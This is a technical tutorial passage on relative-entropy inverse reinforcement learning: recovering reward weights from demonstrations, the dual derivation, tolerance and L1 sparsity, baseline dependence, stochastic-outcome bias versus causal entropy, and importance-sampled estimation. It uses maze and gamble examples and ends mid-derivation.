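# Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and reward shaping from demonstrations

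## What it means to recover a reward and to shape learning with it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function that scores each step, and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or other expert doing the task. The inferred reward is one that would account for the demonstrated behaviour. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) proposed a version of IRL that needs no model of how the environment responds to actions. It looks for behaviour that matches the demonstrations while departing as little as possible from some reference behaviour, and this calculation also yields the reward. An engineer can then train an agent on the recovered reward alone, or add it to an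 existing reward to guide learning, which is known as shaping.

A maze shows why someone would want to recover a reward or shape learning with it. The agent earns 1 on reaching the exit and 0 on every other step. This environment reward, which defines the task, is sparse because almost every step scores the same. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that sparse rewards are easy to write and understand. However, they carry little information until the end. If the route has ten junctions with two ways on at each, and a wrong turn ends the attempt, an agent that chooses at random gets out about once in 1,024 tries and scores zero on all the others.

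A person who knows a maze can walk it in a minute but would find it harder to write a more helpful reward for it. Points for reducing the straight-line distance to the exit are misleading when the correct route doubles back, and it's not obvious how many points to deduct for bumping into a wall. Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe the same problem with driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could write down how a good driver trades off following distance, speed, lane and other factors.

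### The maze as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Boularias and colleagues write as (S, A, T, R, d₀, γ). S is the set of states, here the cells of the maze, and A is the set of actions, here a step north, south, east or west. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On a slippery floor, a step north might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the agent where it was. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. R(s, a) is the reward, d₀ is the distribution of starting cells, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's value for each step it is delayed.

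A policy, written π, is a rule for acting: for every cell it specifies an action, or a probability for each action. One attempt at the task produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

With γ = 0.99, an attempt that reaches the exit at t = 50 has a return of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and one that reaches it at t = 100 has a return of about 0.37. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the average over randomness in the start, the floor and the policy's choices.

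IRL needs some restriction on what a reward can look like, and the usual early choice was a linear one:

R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a)

Each fᵢ is a feature, a measurable property of a step, and each θᵢ is its weight. In the maze, f₁ could be 1 when a step reaches the exit and f₂ could be 1 when the agent walks into a wall. The feature count of a trajectory is the discounted sum of a feature's values along it. An attempt that hits a wall at t = 3 and t = 10 and reaches the exit at t = 50 has an exit count of 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, and a wall count of 0.99³ + 0.99¹⁰, about 1.87. With weights of 1 for the exit and −0.1 for hitting a wall, its return is 0.61 − 0.19 = 0.42. Under a linear reward, the return is the weighted sum of the feature counts, so it depends only on the weights and those counts.

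### Working back from behaviour

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. Most of the difficulty is in defining "best explains".

A simpler approach skips the reward and trains a classifier, using each cell in the recordings as an input and the action the person took there as its label. This supervised approach is called behavioural cloning, and it sometimes works very well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN project of 1988, which steered a real vehicle with a neural network whose one hidden layer had five units. Steering along a road is mostly a matter of reacting to what is in view, but solving a maze takes more than that.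 In a maze, the clone has a problem that ordinary classifiers don't have, because its own actions determine which inputs it meets next. One wrong turn at a junction can put it in a corridor that the person never entered and the training data don't cover.

A reward also covers the strange corridor, because an agent trained to value the exit can learn a way back from anywhere it can explore. Arora and Doshi add that a reward transfers better than a policy to a changed environment. If the floor becomes more slippery, for example, the old policy may be useless, but the exit is still worth 1.

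Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with simple imitation on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, only a few of which had any reward. Actions failed 30% of the time. Their IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrated trajectories. The imitator, which repeated the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. But the conditions favoured IRL. The expert was optimal, the features could express the true reward exactly, and the learner had an exact solver for the MDP. The imitator was also about the weakest form of cloning, because it moved at random in unfamiliar cells.

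### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward is 0 everywhere in the maze, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. This reward fits the recordings perfectly but is useless for learning because it doesn't distinguish between policies. Any other constant reward has the same problem if all attempts last equally long. If an attempt ends at the exit, a positive constant favours staying inside.

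Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this observation to Stuart Russell in 1998 and note that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that doubling every reward never changes the optimal policy, so that ambiguity is harmless. Many other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. Suppose the person always walks through the north wing of the maze. A penalty of 5 on some cell in the south wing then fits the recordings as well as no penalty, but the difference matters when the agent starts in the south wing.

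Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and wrote early algorithms to deal with it. They found all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then picked from these the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the others. This excludes a constant reward, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell described their choice as a natural heuristic, which is fair, because a person's actual preferences need not make every alternative look as bad as possible.

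Abbeel and Ng changed the target. If the return is weights times counts, then a policy whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's must earn the same return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. So the learner can aim for the counts and leave the true weights unknown. Their algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy and repeats the following cycle:

- Find the weights, within a fixed bound on their size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
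- Solve the MDP for the reward those weights define, and add the resulting policy to the collection.
- Stop once the margin is no larger than a small tolerance ε.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies performs within ε of the demonstrator under any weights inside the bound. Abbeel and Ng also tried the method in a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. The learned weight on collisions was about −0.08 for careful driving and +0.23 for a style that consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. Those signs make sense, but the guarantee covers only the policy's performance, not the weights. That is enough for imitating the demonstrated driving, but it gives less support for using the reward elsewhere, as shaping requires.

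Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) returned to the margin idea in maximum margin planning, which fits a reward by penalising disagreement between the learned policy and the demonstrated one. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that margins work poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. This is normally the case with human demonstrators. They also objected to plain feature matching because many policies produce the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for preferring one of them. They proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy.

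### Entropy and relative entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its outcomes. At a junction where the agent goes left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Choosing between the two corridors with a fair coin toss gives an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. Going left nine times in ten gives 0.325, and always going left gives 0.

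Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

If P assigns probability 0.9 to going left and 0.1 to going right, and Q assigns 0.5 to each, then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368. Swapping P and Q gives 0.511, so the order matters. The value 0.368 is also the entropy of Q, 0.693, minus the entropy of P, 0.325. When Q is uniform, relative entropy is the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of P, so minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising the entropy of P.

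Adding a third exit to the junction, straight ahead, shows how this breaks ties. The demonstrator went left nine times in ten, and the only feature counts left turns, so any split of the remaining 10% between right and straight matches the count. Maximum entropy gives each of them 5%, since the data give no reason to prefer either. Now suppose a baseline policy, a reference way of behaving, goes straight three times as often as right. Minimising relative entropy to that baseline keeps left at 90% and splits the rest in the baseline's 3:1 ratio, giving 7.5% to straight and 2.5% to right.

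Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy principle to whole paths. When actions have certain outcomes, the resulting distribution that matches the feature counts gives each path a probability proportional to exp(Σᵢ θᵢfᵢ), where fᵢ is the path's count for feature i and the sum is the path's reward. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. An imperfect demonstrator's clumsy route is less likely than a good one, but it no longer contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator was pursuing the reward.

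They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement was statistically significant but not large. Good route predictions also don't show that the fitted weights are the drivers' real preferences.

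A road map gives the transition function T, since turning left puts you on the street to the left, but in most tasks T is not given. Boularias and colleagues observe that the likelihood in the maximum-entropy method cannot be calculated when T is unknown, and that many other IRL methods solve a complete MDP at every iteration. A reinforcement learning algorithm could solve the MDP without a model, but it would need a great many attempts each time. The main practical attraction of their relative-entropy method is that it uses sampled attempts in place of the model.

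### Replacing a reward and shaping one

How to use the recovered reward depends on whether anyone can write down the environment reward. Nobody can write one down for driving well, so the recovered reward has to replace it. The recovered reward is then the agent's only objective, so any mistake in it becomes part of the agent's goal.

In the maze, suppose the person's route happens to run over red tiles, and the fitted reward is 0.1 for each step on red as well as 1 for the exit. Fifty steps on red followed by the exit return 3.95 + 0.61 = 4.56. Pacing up and down on the red tiles forever returns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so an agent that optimises this reward well will never leave the maze. A good fit should rule out such weights, because endless pacing gives a much higher red-tile count than the demonstrations, but it can do so only if the trajectories used in the fit include some pacing.

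In the original maze, the environment reward is correct but slow to learn from. Osa and colleagues explain that demonstrations are still useful because they cut down the enormous amount of exploration the agent would otherwise need. The most common way to use them is to train an initial policy by imitation and then improve it by trial and error, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo. Shaping instead adds the information from the demonstrations to the reward. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*. They note that nobody can guarantee the quality of a demonstration, which is a good reason to keep the true reward as well. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*, Suay, Brys and colleagues used a reward from relative-entropy IRL for the shaping.

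Adding the recovered reward directly to the environment reward is still unsafe. If the agent earns 0.1 per red tile and 1 for the exit, the result is the same endless pacing. To leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, the hint has to be a discounted difference in a potential (a function of the state) between one step and the next. A bad hint in that form should only delay the agent, which searches the wrong corridors first and finds the exit later. However, the guarantee about optimal policies does not help if training ends before the agent reaches one.

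Both uses require demonstrations recorded in enough detail to compute the features. Choosing the features takes the most judgement. If none of them distinguishes the exit from a dead end, no choice of weights can reward the exit more than the dead end. Both uses also require access to the environment or a simulator, first to collect trajectories for the fit and then, usually in far greater numbers, to train the agent. Shaping also requires an environment reward, but a signal of success or failure is enough. Replacing the reward requires an independent way to judge the trained agent, such as having a person watch it, because an agent can score highly on a wrong reward and still do the task badly.

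### The procedure in order

1. Record the demonstrations, and note any conditions (starting cells, layouts) that they leave out.
2. Choose the features and compute their average counts over the demonstrations.
3. Choose a baseline policy. Run a sampling policy, which may be a different one, and record the trajectories it produces.
4. Fit the weights so that the model's feature counts agree with the demonstrated counts to within a chosen tolerance, reweighting the sampled trajectories to estimate the model's counts.
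5. Check the recovered reward before training on it, especially in states outside the demonstrations.
6. If there is no environment reward, train the agent on the recovered reward. If there is one, turn the recovered reward into a potential and add the resulting shaping reward to the environment reward.
7. Judge a shaped agent by the environment reward alone, against an agent that learned without the hint. Judge an agent trained only on the recovered reward by whether it does the task.

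## How the relative-entropy formulation is derived

Boularias and colleagues use constrained optimisation to find behaviour that matches the demonstrations and stays close to a baseline policy. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints.

### The optimisation problem

Suppose every attempt lasts H steps. A baseline policy π_b, acting in the real environment, produces each possible trajectory τ with probability

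Q(τ) = d₀(s₁) × Πₜ T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) × Πₜ π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Only the last product depends on the policy. The transition function T is usually unknown, so Q(τ) can't be computed. The derivation doesn't need its value, however, and T cancels when the weights are estimated from sampled trajectories.

Let P be any other distribution over the same trajectories. Write fᵢ(τ) for the count of feature i along τ, and f̂ᵢ for the average of that count over the demonstrations. The problem is to choose P so as to minimise

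D(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ))

subject to

|Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i

where the sums run over all trajectories, and the probabilities P(τ) are non-negative and add up to 1.

The tolerance εᵢ allows for sampling error in the demonstrations. If a person reaches the exit in 18 of 20 recordings, their long-run success rate is probably near 90% but not exactly 90%. Boularias and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on maximum entropy. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007), the fullest account of that work, models where bird species live from lists of sightings, often a hundred or fewer per species. The average temperature at the sightings almost never equals the average over the species' whole range, so a model that must match the sightings exactly usually excludes the true distribution. Boularias and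 colleagues set each εᵢ from the number of demonstrations, using a standard bound on sampling error.

The constraints use only the demonstrator's counts, so the demonstrator needn't be optimal. Relative entropy is strictly convex in P and the constraints are linear, so the problem has at most one solution. A solution exists if some mixture of the trajectories the baseline can produce has counts within the tolerances.

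### From the Lagrangian to the reward weights

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to give each constraint a multiplier, which acts as a price for breaking it. The absolute value in the tolerance constraint hides two limits: the model's count may not exceed f̂ᵢ + εᵢ or fall below f̂ᵢ − εᵢ. Call the multiplier on the upper limit uᵢ and the one on the lower limit vᵢ, both at least 0. With a positive tolerance the count can't sit at both limits at once, so at least one multiplier is 0 at the solution. Writing θᵢ = vᵢ − uᵢ then makes uᵢ + vᵢ equal to |θᵢ|, and the Lagrangian is

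L = Σ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)) − Σᵢ θᵢ(Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ) − Σᵢ |θᵢ|εᵢ + η(Σ P(τ) − 1)

The multiplier η keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to the probability of any single trajectory is 0:

ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)) + 1 − Σᵢ θᵢfᵢ(τ) + η = 0

Rearranging gives P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(Σᵢ θᵢfᵢ(τ) − η − 1). The constant η must take whatever value makes the total 1, which leaves

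P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))

Here θ·f(τ) is short for Σᵢ θᵢfᵢ(τ). An exponential is never negative, so the condition P(τ) ≥ 0 holds without further work.

The quantity θ·f(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under a linear reward with weights θ, so Boularias and colleagues can treat the multipliers as reward weights. The solution P multiplies each trajectory's probability under the baseline Q by the exponential of its return, then rescales. P also maximises expected return minus D(P‖Q), so it describes someone who seeks reward but is penalised for departing from the baseline.

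The weights are still unknown at this point. Putting the solution back into the Lagrangian turns the first term into θ·E[f] − ln Z(θ), where E[f] stands for the model's counts. The θ·E[f] parts cancel, leaving the dual function:

g(θ) = Σᵢ θᵢf̂ᵢ − ln Z(θ) − Σᵢ |θᵢ|εᵢ

The maximum of g(θ) over all θ equals the smallest achievable relative entropy, so maximising g solves the original problem with far fewer unknowns. In a maze with four actions, a fifty-step attempt has about 10³⁰ possible action sequences. The original problem would need a separate probability for each sequence, while the dual has one unknown per feature.

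The slope of g in the direction of one weight is

∂g/∂θᵢ = f̂ᵢ − Σ P(τ|θ) fᵢ(τ) − αᵢεᵢ

where αᵢ is 1 if θᵢ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. In words, it is the demonstrated count minus the model's count, with an adjustment for the tolerance. If the model reaches the exit less often than the demonstrator, the weight on the exit goes up. The function is concave, so repeated small steps uphill lead to the overall maximum and can't get stuck at a lower one. It has a corner wherever a weight is 0, which is why Boularias and colleagues speak of a subgradient.

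Without the tolerance term, the dual g(θ) is the average of ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)) over the demonstrations. Since Q doesn't depend on θ, maximising g gives the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable. Dudík and colleagues state this equivalence between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood for the general case.

### An exit that the baseline rarely reaches

Take a maze with a single feature, whose count is 1 if the attempt reaches the exit and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline reaches the exit in 10% of attempts and the demonstrator in 90%. Then

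Z(θ) = 0.9 + 0.1e^θ

and the model reaches the exit with probability 0.1e^θ/(0.9 + 0.1e^θ), or e^θ/(9 + e^θ).

With no tolerance, this has to equal 0.9, so e^θ = 81 and θ = ln 81 ≈ 4.39. The 81 is the ratio of the demonstrator's odds of reaching the exit (9 to 1) to the baseline's (1 to 9).

With a tolerance of 0.1, any success rate between 80% and 100% satisfies the constraint. The rate closest to the baseline is 80%, which has odds of 4 to 1, so the factor is 36 and θ = ln 36 = 3.58. The table below gives the slope of the dual at several weights.

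| θ | Model reaches the exit | Slope, no tolerance | Slope, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| 2 | 45% | +0.45 | +0.35 |
| 3.58 | 80% | +0.10 | 0 |
| 4.39 | 90% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 98% | −0.08 | −0.18 |

The duality holds in this example. At θ = 4.39, the dual is 0.9 × 4.39 − ln 9 = 1.76. The relative entropy between a 90% and a 10% success rate is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), which is also 1.76.

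With a skilled person and an easy maze, it is common for every demonstration to succeed. With no tolerance, the model would then have to reach the exit with probability 1, which no finite θ achieves. The dual keeps rising towards ln 10 = 2.3026 without reaching it. At θ = 10 it is 2.3022, so the weight an optimiser returns depends mostly on when it stops. The best P still exists and consists of the baseline's successful attempts in their original proportions, but the exponential form only approaches it in the limit as θ grows.

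A tolerance keeps the weight θ finite. With ε = 0.1, the model needs to succeed only 90% of the time, and θ returns to 4.39. With ε = 0.01, θ is 6.79. When the demonstrations are flawless, the tolerance alone sets the size of the weight. Likewise, the weight of a feature that never appears in the demonstrations, such as hitting a wall, falls without limit unless there is a tolerance.

### How the tolerance sets weak weights to zero

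The term Σᵢ |θᵢ|εᵢ in the dual is an L1 penalty, which penalizes each weight in proportion to its absolute value. It shrinks large weights, as when the exit's weight fell from 4.39 to 3.58, and sets some weights to exactly 0.

A second feature, which records whether the agent turned left at the first junction, shows why. The baseline turns left half the time, and the turn makes no difference to reaching the exit. The demonstrator turned left in 11 of 20 recordings, or 55%. Exact matching gives left turns a weight of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, so the agent would receive a small reward for turning left, even though the demonstrator's one extra left turn was probably due to chance.

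With a tolerance of 0.1, the baseline's 50% is already close enough. At θ = 0, increasing the weight raises the rest of the dual at a rate of 0.05 per unit, but the penalty subtracts 0.1 per unit. Decreasing the weight lowers the rest of the dual and also incurs the penalty. The maximum is therefore at the corner, where the weight is exactly 0. In general, a weight stays at 0 whenever the demonstrated count lies within εᵢ of the model's count, computed with all the other weights in place. Even if turning left did help the agent reach the exit, left turns might not need their own weight, because rewarding the exit would already make them more frequent.

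A penalty on the square of the weight, by contrast, has a slope of 0 when the weight is 0, so even a tiny mismatch moves the weight a little, and every feature ends up with some reward. The rule in Boularias and colleagues sets αᵢ to 1 when the weight is 0, so a program that follows it literally will move back and forth across 0 in smaller and smaller steps. Rounding very small weights to 0 easily fixes this.

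The L1 penalty lets an engineer try many candidate features. Dudík and colleagues showed that, with high probability, their penalised model predicts almost as well as the best model of the same exponential form. The gap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies that factor by about 1.7. However, the guarantee covers prediction, and a model can predict well while assigning the reward to the wrong feature.

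For example, suppose every trajectory that reaches the exit crosses one particular tile, and no other trajectory does. The exit and the tile then have identical counts. If their tolerances are equal, the weights aren't unique even though the probabilities are, because putting a weight of 3.58 on the exit, putting it on the tile, or splitting it between them in any proportion gives the same P and the same penalty.

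A constant feature is a less harmful case. In one experiment, Boularias and colleagues included a feature worth 1 in every state. If all trajectories have the same length, the feature's count is the same for each of them and its effect cancels in P, so without a tolerance its weight could take any value. With a tolerance, the penalty sets the weight to 0, which removes the ambiguity about adding a constant to the reward.

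### Maximum entropy and policy search

Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential formula of maximum-entropy IRL for actions with certain outcomes. For environments with chance in them, they multiplied in the transition probabilities by a heuristic argument. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a proper derivation. They proved that the resulting formula is the distribution that matches the demonstrated counts while staying closest, in relative entropy, to a reference made of the environment's dynamics alone:

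reference(τ) = d₀(s₁) × Πₜ T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The proof follows the same steps as the one above, except that there is no tolerance and Q has an extra factor, the baseline policy's probability for each action. Maximum-entropy IRL and relative-entropy IRL are therefore the same model with different reference distributions.

If the baseline picks uniformly among four actions, that extra factor is 1/4 per step. When all trajectories have the same length, the factor is the same for each, so it cancels between Q(τ) and Z(θ) and the two methods agree. When lengths differ, a uniform baseline makes a 12-step trajectory 16 times less likely, relative to a 10-step one, than maximum entropy does. Boularias and colleagues avoid this difference by fixing the length, but it matters in a maze where trajectories end at the exit.

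Snoswell and colleagues also write that their formulation gives unique reward weights. The weights are unique only if no feature's count is a combination of the others, as the example of the exit and the tile shows.

The exponential form has another ancestor, which Boularias and colleagues name as their inspiration: Relative Entropy Policy Search (REPS), a reinforcement learning method that Peters, Mülling and Altün described in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010). REPS starts with a known reward. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose distribution of states and actions stays within a set relative entropy of the data collected so far. The limit is there because a policy that moves far from its data relies on actions that nobody has tested properly. The solution is

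π(a|s) ∝ q(s, a) exp(δ(s, a)/η)

where q is the distribution of the data, η is the multiplier on the limit, and δ measures how much better an action is than the estimated value of the state. Relative-entropy IRL exchanges the known and the unknown. It knows how the demonstrator behaved and solves for the reward, so relative entropy moves from the constraint into the objective.

### What the choice of baseline assumes

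The fitted weights describe how the demonstrator differs from the baseline, so the same demonstrations give different rewards with different baselines. In the maze, with a demonstrator who succeeds 90% of the time and no tolerance, a baseline that succeeds 1% of the time gives the exit a weight of 6.79, and a 50% baseline gives 2.20. A 90% baseline gives 0, because it already matches the demonstrator's success rate, and a 95% baseline gives −0.75, which is a penalty for reaching the exit.

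None of these answers is wrong. Each P succeeds 90% of the time, but when the baseline Q is already competent, Q accounts for much of that success and the reward accounts for less. That's fine for predicting the demonstrator, but it can leave out of the reward what a new agent would need to learn from it.

With a random baseline, more of the demonstrated behaviour has to be explained by the reward. Arora and Doshi describe an uninformed baseline as effectively giving a uniform distribution over trajectories, which holds when trajectories have equal length and actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, as on a slippery floor, Q still favours trajectories in which the more likely outcomes occur.

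The baseline also limits which trajectories are possible. If Q(τ) is 0, then P(τ) is 0 whatever the weights, because 0 times an exponential is 0. A baseline that never opens doors therefore can't account for a demonstrator who does. Picking actions at random avoids this in principle, but the interesting trajectories may be so rare that a sample contains none, as with the route that a random agent finds once in 1,024 tries.

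REPS similarly depends on its starting point. When Peters and colleagues used it to choose strokes in simulated robot table tennis, a policy that began with a success rate of about 24% could stall at about 39%, while a better starting policy reached up to about 59%.

Training an agent on the weights alone introduces a further problem, because P balances reward against distance from the baseline, while an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises only reward. Suppose the demonstrator touches a wall in 30% of attempts and the baseline does so in 10%. The fitted weight on touching the wall is ln 3.86 = 1.35, and P gives this event a probability of 30%, matching the demonstrator. An agent that simply maximises the reward will touch the wall in every attempt if it can do so without losing anything else, because it lacks the penalty for leaving the baseline that the weight assumes.

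### Why the solution also changes the odds of luck

The formula P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ) reweights the probability of the whole trajectory, including the environment's transitions. If random transitions can affect the feature counts, the model makes lucky transitions more likely along with good actions.

This example has one decision and one feature. A safe action always gives a feature count of 0.5, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The baseline policy chooses each action with equal probability. The calculation below uses θ = 5.

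| Outcome | Baseline probability | exp(5 × count) | Model probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.50 | 12.2 | 0.44 |
| Gamble and win | 0.05 | 148.4 | 0.53 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.45 | 1 | 0.03 |

The model gambles 56% of the time and wins 94% of its gambles. No policy can win that often, since the real chance of winning stays at 10%. The model's average count is 0.75, but the best any policy can achieve is 0.5, by always playing safe. An agent that copied the model's action probabilities would get 0.27, which is worse than the baseline's 0.30.

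Gleave and Toyer explain the effect as a "log cost". Moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential makes a trajectory's score its return plus the log-probability of its transitions. A transition with probability one half therefore lowers the score by only ln 2, or 0.69, which a large enough return can outweigh. In their example, an agent can take a slow, certain path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. With enough discounting of later rewards, the agent prefers the shortcut under this formula, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

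Snoswell and colleagues derived the same formula. They interpret it as a policy whose action probabilities can change over time, and say that it stays close to the natural dynamics. When outcomes are random, Gleave and Toyer's objection is stronger than this interpretation, because the objective penalises departures from the dynamics but does not rule them out. In the gamble, the model departs from the dynamics in exchange for a higher count. The rigorous derivation justifies the formula as the solution to a minimisation problem, but a policy may not be able to produce P.

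The error carries over into the fitted weights. Suppose the demonstrator plays safe nine times in ten, for an average count of 0.46. Exact matching gives θ = 1.77 and a model that plays safe 62% of the time and wins 39% of its gambles. An agent using those action probabilities would average 0.35. Boularias and colleagues state that the returns of the expert and of the policy extracted from P differ by at most Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ|, which would be 0 here. That bound holds for P itself, but it fails for a policy read off from P's action probabilities as soon as luck affects the counts.

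In this example the recovered reward still has the right sign, and an agent trained on it would learn to play safe. With richer features, the recovered reward can be misleading. Suppose one feature records a win, another records the safe action, and the demonstrator gambles 80% of the time because they want the prize. They win 8% of all attempts and lose 72%. The ratio of wins to losses is the same as the baseline's, so the fitted weight on winning is exactly 0, and a weight of −1.39 on the safe action accounts for the gambling. An agent trained on that reward would keep gambling even if the prize were removed.

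How much this matters depends on the task. The problem disappears if actions have deterministic outcomes, because the exponential can then change only the action probabilities. It also disappears if chance doesn't affect the features. Boularias and colleagues recovered a reward similar to the true one in a gridworld where 30% of moves failed, so moderate randomness need not ruin the result. The problem is more of a concern in tasks where rare chance events have large effects.

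### How causal entropy avoids the problem

The minimisation goes wrong because it lets P be any distribution over trajectories. Suppose P has to come from an actual policy π acting in the real environment. Then P and Q contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel in ln(P/Q), and the relative entropy becomes

D(P‖Q) = E[Σₜ ln(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_b(aₜ|sₜ))]

Only the agent's actions now contribute to the relative entropy. If the baseline is uniform, minimising it is the same as maximising causal entropy, which is the expected entropy of the agent's choices when each choice depends only on what the agent knows at the time. Ziebart introduced maximum causal entropy IRL on this basis, and Gleave and Toyer recommend it over ordinary maximum entropy whenever outcomes are random. They point out that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the environment's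 responses, so maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. Their version also discounts the entropy of later actions.

Computing the policy takes a recursion backwards from the end of the task. Write W(s, a) for the value of an action and V(s) for the value of a state:

W(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp W(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(W(s, a) − V(s))

Ordinary planning sets a state's value to the value of its best action. This formulation instead uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over actions, so good actions are likely but not certain. The average over next states s′ is outside the exponential, so a lucky transition raises the value only in proportion to its probability.

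With θ = 5, the safe action is worth 2.5 and the gamble is worth 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The policy gambles 12% of the time and wins a tenth of those gambles. The relative-entropy solution instead takes the exponential before averaging, which values the gamble at ln(0.1e⁵ + 0.9) = 2.76, more than the safe action's 2.5.

Causal entropy also improves the fit. For the demonstrator who plays safe nine times in ten, it gives θ = 5.49 and a policy that plays safe exactly 90% of the time. For the demonstrator who wants the prize, it doesn't determine a single reward. Any weights for which a tenth of the win weight, minus the safe weight, equals 1.39 fit equally well, including 13.9 for winning and 0 for playing safe. The fit therefore allows the true explanation, that the demonstrator wants the prize, which the relative-entropy fit excludes.

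REPS also has a safeguard that relative-entropy IRL lacks. Peters and colleagues require the state distribution to be consistent with the transition probabilities, at least as measured by their features. Their δ also averages over next states.

Causal entropy requires averaging over s′, which takes either the transition function or repeated samples of the same action in the same state. Relative-entropy IRL was attractive because it needed neither. For IRL methods that work without a model, Gleave and Toyer instead assume that the environment is deterministic. Anyone who uses relative-entropy IRL in a stochastic environment can at least measure the resulting error by running the policy derived from P and comparing its actual feature counts with the demonstrated ones. In the gamble, these would be 0.35 and 0.46, respectively.

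## Estimating the reward from demonstrations and sampled behaviour

Fitting the reward means adjusting each weight until the model's feature counts match the demonstrator's to within the tolerance. The demonstrator's counts are calculated directly from the recordings. The model's counts are an average over every possible trajectory, and calculating them exactly requires the transition function T. Boularias and colleagues instead estimate this average from trajectories they collect by running a policy in the environment.

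### How the transition probabilities cancel

The probability of a trajectory has one part that depends on the environment and one that depends on the policy:

D(τ) = d₀(s₁) × Πₜ T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

U_b(τ) = Πₜ π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The baseline distribution is Q(τ) = D(τ)U_b(τ). A sampling policy, which may differ from the baseline, produces trajectory τ with probability D(τ)U_s(τ), where U_s(τ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities along τ.

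Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. It weights each sample by how much more likely that sample is under the distribution of interest. Here the ratio is

P(τ) / (D(τ)U_s(τ)) = D(τ)U_b(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / (Z(θ) D(τ)U_s(τ))

D(τ) appears above and below the line, so it cancels and takes T with it. The normalising constant Z(θ) still contains T, because it is a sum over Q. But the same samples can estimate Z(θ) too, as the average of (U_b(τ)/U_s(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ)), where D(τ) has cancelled again. So give each sampled trajectory the importance weight

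w(τ) = (U_b(τ)/U_s(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ))

and the estimated slope of the dual function for reward weight θᵢ becomes

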